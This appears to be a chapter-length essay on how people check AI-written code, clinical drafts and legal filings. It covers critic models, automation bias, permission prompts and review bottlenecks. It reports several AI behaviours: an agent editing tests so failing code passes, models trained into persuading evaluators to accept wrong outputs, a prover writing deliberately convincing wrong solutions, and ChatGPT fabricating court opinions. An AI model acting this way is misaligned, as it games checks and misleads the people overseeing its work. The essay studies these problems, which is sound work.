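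An agent that writes both the code and the tests is likely to repeat any misreading of the task in both, so it is safer for someone else to supply the expected results, preferably before the code is written, which is the kind of preparation Wei describes. If the agent can edit the tests, the programmer should also check the diff for changes to the expected results, since the agent can make a failing test pass by changing the test instead of fixing the code.

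### Critics

A critic is a model that reads another model's output and points out possible faults to a person. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained an influential early critic, CriticGPT, from a model in the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

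In the evaluation, CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers missed bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they did not know the software libraries involved. For ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. A person had already noticed those errors, so the comparison is weak evidence about errors that people overlook.

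CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and complained about trivia more often than people did. The researchers could make it list more or fewer problems, but longer critiques included more real bugs and more false alarms. The researchers did not know what balance would be best.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of whether a critic's comments save the hotel programmer time. Suppose the comments raise the share of bad drafts she catches from 60% to 80%. If 30% of drafts are bad and each missed error takes 90 minutes more of her time than a redo, the extra catches save her 0.3 × 0.2 × 90 = 5.4 minutes per draft. If the critic makes four comments on every draft, good or bad, and she needs one minute to judge each, her net saving is 1.4 minutes per draft. If she needs two minutes for each, she loses 2.6 minutes per draft, even though she catches more errors.

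When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and less often added their own. Their critiques were more complete than those of contractors working alone but contained more false alarms. They contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own critiques but were no more complete. The contractors therefore mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, and they would probably also have missed a fault that it missed.

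The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who reviewed the answer with the critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Without a critique, second reviewers marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reading a confident complaint may have persuaded some reviewers to agree, so the difference doesn't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding faults.

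All these tests used short pieces of code. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many lines or several files, which are common in the work of today's agents.

### Training models to write checkable answers

OpenAI researchers also tried training a model to make its answers easier to check (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). They first trained a model on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

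The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover sometimes had to write a correct solution that the verifier would accept, and sometimes an incorrect one that would fool it. After each round, they retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool. Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions the prover wrote when its task was to be correct. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

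The prover's solutions were clearer, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". A model might avoid this by working out the answer by any method and then writing a separate, checkable solution.

The training also produced a model that was good at writing convincing wrong solutions. Contractors got worse over the rounds at judging these solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed. In one late example, the only error was that the prover had translated the word problem into the wrong equation. A person who checks only the arithmetic will miss such an error, and has to compare the first line of the solution with the question to catch it.

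Unlike the training that Wen and colleagues studied, this game rewarded the prover for being convincing only when its solution was correct, or incorrect if it was playing the deceptive role. The researchers could do this because they already had the answers to the maths problems, but most office work has no answer key. The method also worked poorly when the verifier was far too small or as large as the prover.

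### Recent studies of AI-assisted review

Models have improved greatly since 2024, but recent studies of code review still suggest that a model critic adds to a human review more than it duplicates it. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 179 pull requests from Java and Python projects in which human reviewers had made 447 suggestions. ChatGPT reviewed the same changes and raised 10% of the points that people had raised. It also raised many other points, of which about 40% were meaningful. A reviewer who read its comments would therefore find some real problems she had missed, but she would have to discard more than half of the extra comments, and she could not rely on ChatGPT to catch what she would have caught herself. The 10% measures how far ChatGPT agreed with people, not what share of all faults it found, because the human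 comments are not a complete list of faults.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment in which developers at a company tried two tools, a co-reviewer that led the review and an assistant that answered their questions. It concludes that models can support reviewers but not replace them, and that the tools should adapt to how each developer prefers to work. The experiment examined how developers perceived and used the tools, so it doesn't show whether the tools helped them catch more faults. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of review from 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. They propose that AI can make review better or worse depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises the work. This also needs testing, because their sources are practitioners' opinions.

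A stricter test would compare the finished work with the draft. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) does this for models that review other models' programs, counting both the faults a review fixes and the new ones it introduces. The same count would make sense for a person who works with a critic. The paper also cites evidence that model reviewers tend to overcorrect when they judge whether code meets its requirements. If the hotel's agent had correctly counted back from 3 p.m., a critic that read "arrival" as midnight might have reported a fault. A programmer who accepted that comment would have replaced a correct rule with a wrong one.

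## Errors people miss when they approve quickly

The hotel programmer's 60% catch rate was invented. In several experiments, people who checked a machine's suggestions caught far fewer faults than that, even when they knew enough to find them. A clear display or a good critic can't help someone who accepts the draft before looking at either.

### Reasonable trust and overreliance

*Overreliance* means accepting model output that the person should have rejected or corrected. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or to stop looking for any. Hurry and lack of knowledge can also cause overreliance.

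A person can miss an error without having relied too much on the model, because some checks take more time than they save. Suppose a model gets only one in 100 of its drafts for the programmer wrong, and missing an error still takes 90 minutes more of her time than catching it and redoing the draft. A six-minute check that catches 60% of faults then saves her 0.01 × 0.6 × 90 = 0.54 minutes on average, so she does better to skip it and accept a faulty draft about once in 100. With the earlier model, which got 30% of drafts wrong, the same check saved 16.2 minutes on average, so skipping it was a poor decision even when the draft turned out to be right. Someone who sees only that she accepted a faulty draft can't tell whether she was careless or sensibly trusted a reliable tool.

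Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, long before language models. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on automation bias and complacency, which is roughly a failure to keep watching a machine that usually works. Complacency arises when a person's manual tasks compete with the machine for her attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice does not cure complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

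The bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, she sends last year's dose even though the new prescription is in the record. In an omission error, she fails to act because the software did not prompt her. For example, if a patient describes an emergency and the draft recommends rest, she may send it without telling him to go to hospital.

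### Why faults get through

Wrong suggestions can strongly affect even people who know the work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

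Part of that gap may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that separates the two effects. Correct advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice left the professionals less accurate than they were with no advice.

Such errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. When 30% of drafts are bad and the hotel programmer catches 60% of those, she finds a fault about every six drafts. If only 1% are bad, she finds one every 167 drafts, after nearly 17 hours of checking. She gets little practice at recognising faults, and almost every check seems to have been a waste. Under the stopping rule in Lijo's model, she should already check for less time when the language model improves. But the rule assumes that a minute of checking is always equally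 effective, and if her attention also fades, she finds fewer faults in the same minute.

People who approve quickly may not learn that they are missing errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues studied whether people adjust to an assistant's track record in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group.

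When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Jones and colleagues concluded that the assistant's record made no difference when participants got no feedback. Participants began with high trust, which fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

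The questions were deliberately hard. A separate group had answered only 47% of them correctly, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against. A programmer who runs the code gets some feedback immediately, but a clinician who sends a wrong reply may not hear about it for weeks, if ever.

Fluent writing may also make errors harder to see. People often take clumsy sentences as a sign of careless work, but a language model writes smoothly whether or not its facts are right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but notes that none of the studies it covers tested it directly. Two other findings give it some support. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators approved more wrong outputs after the models had learned to convince them. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with a model persuaded people much more than a bare statement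 of the same answer, but a conversation also contains reasons, so its fluency may not explain the difference.

Time pressure shortens the search, and the programmer's catch rate fell to about 37% when she spent half as long checking. People also seem to consider how much work a rejection would bring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people labelling data with an AI system's help corrected fewer of its wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. Accepting a diff with a single keystroke saves time on every good draft, but if rejecting a diff means writing a new request and waiting again, a tired programmer has a reason to decide the draft is probably fine.

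### Doctors and drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with the kind of draft that doctors already receive at work. In a simulation, they asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

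*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, reports how 20 doctors handled four AI-generated drafts that contained errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least another fifth edited it and left the error in. A hospital therefore could not treat edits as proof that doctors had checked a draft carefully.

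Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were good. If the hotel programmer also caught only a third of bad drafts, her average time per change would rise from 28.8 minutes to 36, and she would do better to write the code herself.

Biro and colleagues' study was a small simulation, and no patient was waiting for an answer. Every doctor worked with drafts, so we can't tell from the study how many would have missed the blood clot when writing from scratch. Doctors also use drafts less readily in practice than the simulation suggests. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots they seldom adopted the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they did. Still, the doctors in the simulation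 knew that their task was to review and edit, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Human review works much better in some other cases. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to expect them, and many were probably words that made no sense in context. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to notice, because the clinician has to recognise that something is missing. In one simulation, editing took an average of 4.5 minutes per note.

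### Pairs compared with the better of the two

Biro and colleagues measured what the doctors missed, but not whether doctors and drafts together did better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

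| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. When the person was the stronger of the two, the pair did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks that the same researchers tested with the same design. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the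 AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also worse at judging when to trust it.

Automation bias alone can't make a person and an AI score lower than the AI by itself, because a person who accepted every suggestion would match the AI's score. The pair scores lower only when the person changes right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. With the fake reviews, the harmful changes outnumbered the helpful ones by four in every 100. Overreliance also kept the pair's score down, because people could have corrected the wrong suggestions they accepted. But the pair fell below the AI because people overruled it when it was right, so a general warning to trust the machine less could have lowered the score further.

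A 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, fits this pattern. Physicians who could use a language model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. That model is old now, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later studies in which doctors gained more from AI, especially when they were also trained to use it.

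The meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before people used chat models at work. About 85% of the results come from tasks with fixed options, where the person chooses an answer instead of correcting a draft. Only 34 of the 370 results come from creating content, which is closer to most of the loops described so far, and those results are more encouraging. The researchers also chose what each experiment measured. A model may beat the hotel programmer on every coding test without knowing about the day rooms, so its higher score would not be a reason to let it work without her.

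### Permission prompts

Claude Code users who have not turned on automatic approval have to answer many permission prompts, most of them about single commands. They approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Most of the commands are probably routine, such as listing files or running a test. If 980 in every 1,000 are harmless, someone who judged every command correctly would approve 98%. A user may also plan to check the finished code instead of each command, but that review can't restore a backup the agent has deleted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers have to judge both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes along the way, and that researchers know little about whether people who are careful with one are careful with the other.

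Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they push back when they have something substantial to judge. The comparison is indirect, since users often reject a sensible plan because they want something else.

To test how closely people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

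Anthropic published the study to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so a low catch rate helped its case. The testers were not working on their own projects, and some may have approved the command because they had nothing to lose. That could lower the catch rate throughout but would not explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Habit probably explains much of the fall, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

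Other research suggests that many users approve to get rid of the prompt. In a screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used the "Always Allow" button for that reason, and only three read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions vendors against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

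Sometimes even a careful reader could not have made a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt told the user too little. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, and the user can't tell from the script's name what it will do to her files.

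People who review finished code also seem to become less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience with them, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of pull requests written by people declined in the same projects over the same period. The paper interprets this as habituation under a growing workload.

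The reviewers might instead have learned that the agents' work was good. The analysis links the change to each reviewer's experience rather than to the date, which makes better models a less likely explanation. But two pieces of work of equal size can differ greatly in difficulty, and approval rates do not show how many faults the reviewers missed. Anthropic's planted command is stronger evidence of missed faults, because every approval of it was a mistake.

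### Invented citations in court

A lawyer can usually check whether a case exists in a minute or two by looking it up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, most often a citation to a nonexistent case. The database contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The vendor Vaquill reports that it had grown to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, with 1,492 of those in the United States.

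The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what appeared to be copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

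They had gone back to the source of the error for confirmation, which is not an independent check. They said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, which made the proper check less convenient for them than for most lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), found that people representing themselves account for most of the American cases in the database. They may not know that a model can invent a court decision, or where to look one up.

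For a lawyer with access to a legal database, looking up each citation is almost certainly worthwhile. If one citation in 100 is invented and a two-minute search reliably exposes it, finding each invented citation takes an average of 200 minutes. The searches are worthwhile if missing one would do more harm than losing that much time. Explaining the error to a judge would take most of the 200 minutes, and the lawyer would also face a fine and have to deal with the client.

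Nobody can work out from the database how often lawyers skip the check, because it omits filings in which they used a model and removed the fabrications, as well as fabrications that no court noticed. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI, and judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fabrications.

A lawyer who confirms that every cited case exists has done only the easy part of the check, because a real case can still be misrepresented. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven instances of misrepresented case law besides the fabrications. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which specialised legal research tools, which retrieve real documents before they answer, still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. It also mentions a court rule that requires filings to verify that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited",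 and somebody has to read the cases to verify that they are accurately cited.

### What the remedies cost

Any remedy that adds time to every check has to save at least that much time by catching more errors. Under the same assumptions as for a critic's comments, each percentage point added to the hotel programmer's catch rate saves 0.27 minutes per draft if 30% of drafts are bad, and 0.027 minutes if 3% are. The table uses illustrative times to show how much several remedies would have to raise her catch rate to save as much time as they add.

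| Remedy | Extra time per draft | Rise needed if 30% are bad | Rise needed if 3% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forced pause | 30 seconds | 2 points | 19 points |
| Noting what a correct draft needs before reading it | 1 minute | 4 points | 37 points |
| Writing her own version first | 30 minutes | Impossible | Impossible |
| Checking one planted fault per 50 drafts | 7 seconds | 0.4 points | 4 points |

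She already catches 60% of the errors, so her catch rate can rise by at most 40 points. With the better model, a note before each draft would have to make her checks almost perfect.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the first three ideas in some form in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. One design asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, another made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. They were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so staff might try to bypass them if a company introduced them.

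When the task is a choice, people can quickly form their own answer before seeing the model's. A clinician can take ten seconds to decide whether a patient's message sounds urgent before she opens the draft. If she decides it does, a draft that mentions only a stomach bug will conflict with her judgement. For a piece of writing or code, producing a complete answer first would mean doing the whole job. The programmer's best substitute is to write down a few expected results, which she could also turn into tests.

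Evidence is mixed on whether accountability helps people catch errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had students and commercial pilots perform simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Those who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made fewer errors. But accountability was self-reported, so the result may partly reflect that conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more. Lawyers are already accountable for what they file, yet the list of invented citations has kept growing since the *Mata* fine, although it might have grown faster without such penalties.

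Accountability gives a reviewer a reason to take the time to check when somebody else, such as the hotel staff, would otherwise bear the consequences of a missed error. It doesn't make her check faster, so if her employer holds her responsible for faults but leaves her no time to look for them, she can only hope there are none.

Planted errors would give a reviewer feedback that ordinary work lacks. Somebody slips a known fault into a small share of the drafts and tells her afterwards whether she caught it. Jones and colleagues did not test planted errors, but participants in their experiments learned to distrust a bad assistant only when they saw the correct answers. One planted error per 50 drafts takes little time to review, but somebody also has to invent realistic faults and make sure that none reaches a customer or a patient.

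It would take her a long time to learn much about her own catch rate from planted errors. After 20 of them, or about 1,000 drafts, an observed rate of 60% would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points. A team can learn faster by pooling its results. The measurement also depends on which errors are planted, since a reviewer may catch every planted typing error and still miss a draft that breaks an unwritten rule.

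Having the agent ask for approval less often is the one remedy that speeds up the loop. A sandbox limits the harm an agent can do by confining it to one area, so the agent can act there without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. If a programmer answers 100 prompts a day at five seconds each, cutting them to 16 would let her spend about 31 seconds on each in the same total time. However, a sandbox that is set up wrongly may let the agent reach more than she thinks.

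Many programmers would welcome fewer interruptions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred to check in at key milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Approving individual commands would not reveal such bugs. It also would not reveal when an agent stays within its permissions but does more than the user asked, which several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had experienced.

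Showing fewer prompts is probably not enough, because about 83% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. People also need better choices and better information. The prototype in *Options, Not Clicks* let users allow an action only within a stated limit, such as one folder or one company's email addresses. In a study of only 16 people, participants granted such limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they did with ordinary prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts also show whether the user could undo the action. If the hotel programmer reads that a script will delete 212 booking records and that no backup exists, she has a reason to stop, which the script's name alone would not have given her.

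## What happens when a team produces more than it can review

So far the hotel programmer has mostly checked drafts that she asked for herself. On a team, a colleague usually also reviews each change before anyone merges it. If five programmers start using coding agents, that colleague has more changes to review from all five. A team's *review capacity* is the amount of output it can check properly in a given time, and a faster model does not by itself increase that capacity.

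### The ceiling and the queue

Suppose a new feature for the booking site takes ten working days from request to release. The team spends three of them writing code, two on review and five on everything else, such as agreeing what the hotel wants and testing the result. If a model made the writing instant, the feature would still take seven days, so delivery would be 10/7 = 1.43 times as fast. Halving the writing time would save a day and a half and make delivery 1.18 times as fast. Dubach's *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of development time. At those shares, making both instant would make delivery between 1.33 and 1.54 times as fast.

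This assumes the other work still takes seven days, but faster writing can make it take longer. If instant writing doubled the review time, the feature would take nine days, and most of the gain would disappear.

Review time can easily double, because changes have to queue. Let *m* be the number of changes a reviewer can handle in a day and *a* the number that arrive, both on average. In the simplest model, changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others. If a change spends *W* days in review on average, including the wait, then *aW* changes are in the queue at a typical moment. A new change has to wait for all of those and then for its own review, each of which takes 1/*m* of a day. So *W* = (*aW* + 1)/*m*, which rearranges to

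*W* = 1 / (*m* − *a*)

For a reviewer who can handle ten changes a day, this gives:

| Changes arriving per day | Average days in review | Changes in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 99 |

When the number of changes rises 19%, from eight a day to 9.5, each change takes four times as long to get through. The review itself still takes a tenth of a day, and the rest is waiting. The reviewer has spare time on average, but she can't save idle time from a quiet day for a busy one. If more than ten changes arrive a day, the queue keeps growing. At 12 a day, it grows by two changes daily, and after 20 working days she is four days behind.

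When she sends a change back, she has to review it again later. If 15% of her reviews end that way, she can finish only 8.5 changes a day instead of ten. If eight arrive each day, the average time in review rises from half a day to two days, not counting the time authors spend on corrections. Agents can therefore slow a team down by producing more changes, by producing changes that need more correction, or both.

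Few teams would let a review queue grow forever. A team can find more reviewers, look at each change less closely, or stop reviewing some changes.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that did all three, a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The firm did not limit their spending on AI tools. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

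Early adopters of AI were already much more productive than their colleagues, so the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI, rather than comparing users with non-users. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If pressure from management led everyone to open 10% more pull requests in some month, only an increase beyond that 10% counted as an effect of AI. Statisticians call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people adopted at different times.

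Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the gain kept growing as developers used it more. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI had multiplied each user's output by 1.46 by the end of the period. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase. When they summarised the effect of adoption as a single step, their estimates ran from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the two lowest, 14% and 18%, were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

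The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in code that the company had started since 2022 and 12% in older code, where it could be due to chance. This difference fits the slowdown METR first measured on mature projects. These figures don't measure how much the added code was worth.

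The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more active developers, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%.

He and colleagues separate reviews with a written comment, which they call substantive, from *silent approvals*, in which the reviewer accepts the change without writing anything. Percentages alone make it look as if people stopped reviewing carefully. Applying them to the growth in volume gives a different picture:

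| Human review | Share before | Share after | For every 100 pull requests before | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

(The silent approvals are what remains after subtracting the other rows, and all the counts are approximate.)

The number of reviews with comments rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did, so the average reviewer commented on about as many changes as before. Nearly all of the added volume went through with a silent approval or no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled.

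The earlier evidence on quick approval gives little reason to assume that most of the 146 were properly checked. A silent approval can still follow a careful review, because some changes need no comment and an AI reviewer may already have raised the point that a person would have made.

The delays looked much like those in the queueing model. As volume outgrew review through 2025, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge for merged pull requests rose to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. But for pull requests that a person had commented on, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and stayed around 73, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company had shortened the average wait by sending fewer changes through the slow queue. By the end, it was also approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

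After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. Developers chose which work to give to AI, so harder tasks may explain part of the delay.

### What a flat revert rate leaves out

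He and colleagues used reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, as a sign of faults. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, although one would expect more faults when so much code went through with less human review.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because a change that breaks the site at once usually gets undone. It is much weaker evidence against other faults. If the hotel's booking form had gone live refusing same-day bookings, the programmer would probably have corrected it with a new change, which counts as a fix, not a revert. Somebody would also have had to notice the fault first, and a guest who can't book a day room may try another hotel without reporting the problem.

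The number of bad changes can also grow while their share stays constant. If 2% of changes are bad enough to undo and a team merges three times as many changes, its users run into three times as many bad ones. At this company, according to the researchers' model, reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so users may well have met more faults even though the share of reverted changes fell.

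The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written work soon after merging it. Authors opened a bug fix in the same project within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. The 0.5-point gap between the two increases could easily be chance. The comparison doesn't count fixes made by colleagues or more than a week later.

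One result could point the other way. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than any other kind of work. The company may have been clearing an old backlog or repairing faults its new code had introduced. Nobody can tell which without the company's list of reported bugs.

Reverts also don't measure what reviewers learn about the system by reading changes, which helps them when part of it breaks a year later. At this company, the number of pull requests that only their author had reviewed rose about ninefold. Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* summarises what Margaret-Anne Storey calls "cognitive debt", which builds up when a team loses its shared understanding of its software faster than it rebuilds it. The effects could take years to appear.

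Other studies of quality disagree. He and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which open-source projects that adopted Cursor sped up temporarily, but their code became more complex and stayed that way. They also cite findings that code written by agents needs more rewriting later and that a shrinking group of experienced developers maintains it. But Borg and colleagues found no penalty in a controlled experiment where developers extended code that others had written with AI.

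*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents with human programmers in popular open-source projects. The agents' pull requests contained warning signs of security problems no more often than people's did, and needed no more follow-up work per line. But the agents differed greatly: the odds of a revert were half the human level for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst. The paper suggests two reasons for the good overall result: agents may write conservative code, and people may give them small, well-specified tasks. If the second reason is right, the result would not carry over to a team that gives its agents all of its work.

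Companies that sell tools for managing software development have also published figures. Dubach reports that Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, compared teams in June 2025 and found that those with high AI use had 98% more merged pull requests, 91% more review time and 9% more bugs. If the 9% covers all bugs, bugs per pull request fell by almost half, but if it is a rate per pull request, quality got worse. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, which sells software for building and testing code, showing that the share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. A failed build takes time to fix, but it is also a fault caught by an automatic check, so the drop doesn't mean that more faults reached users. Both firms gain if customers believe that AI has created a problem for them to measure or manage.

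He and colleagues' study is more independent, although its lead author has since moved to Microsoft, which sells coding tools. Together, these studies indicate that an immediate jump in serious faults is unlikely. They are much weaker evidence about slow damage, because most cover only the weeks after a merge. They also date from a time when people still reviewed a good deal of the code. Even at the company He and colleagues studied, people looked at two thirds of pull requests, so its record is a poor guide to what would happen if that share fell to a tenth.

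### How much of the extra code reaches users

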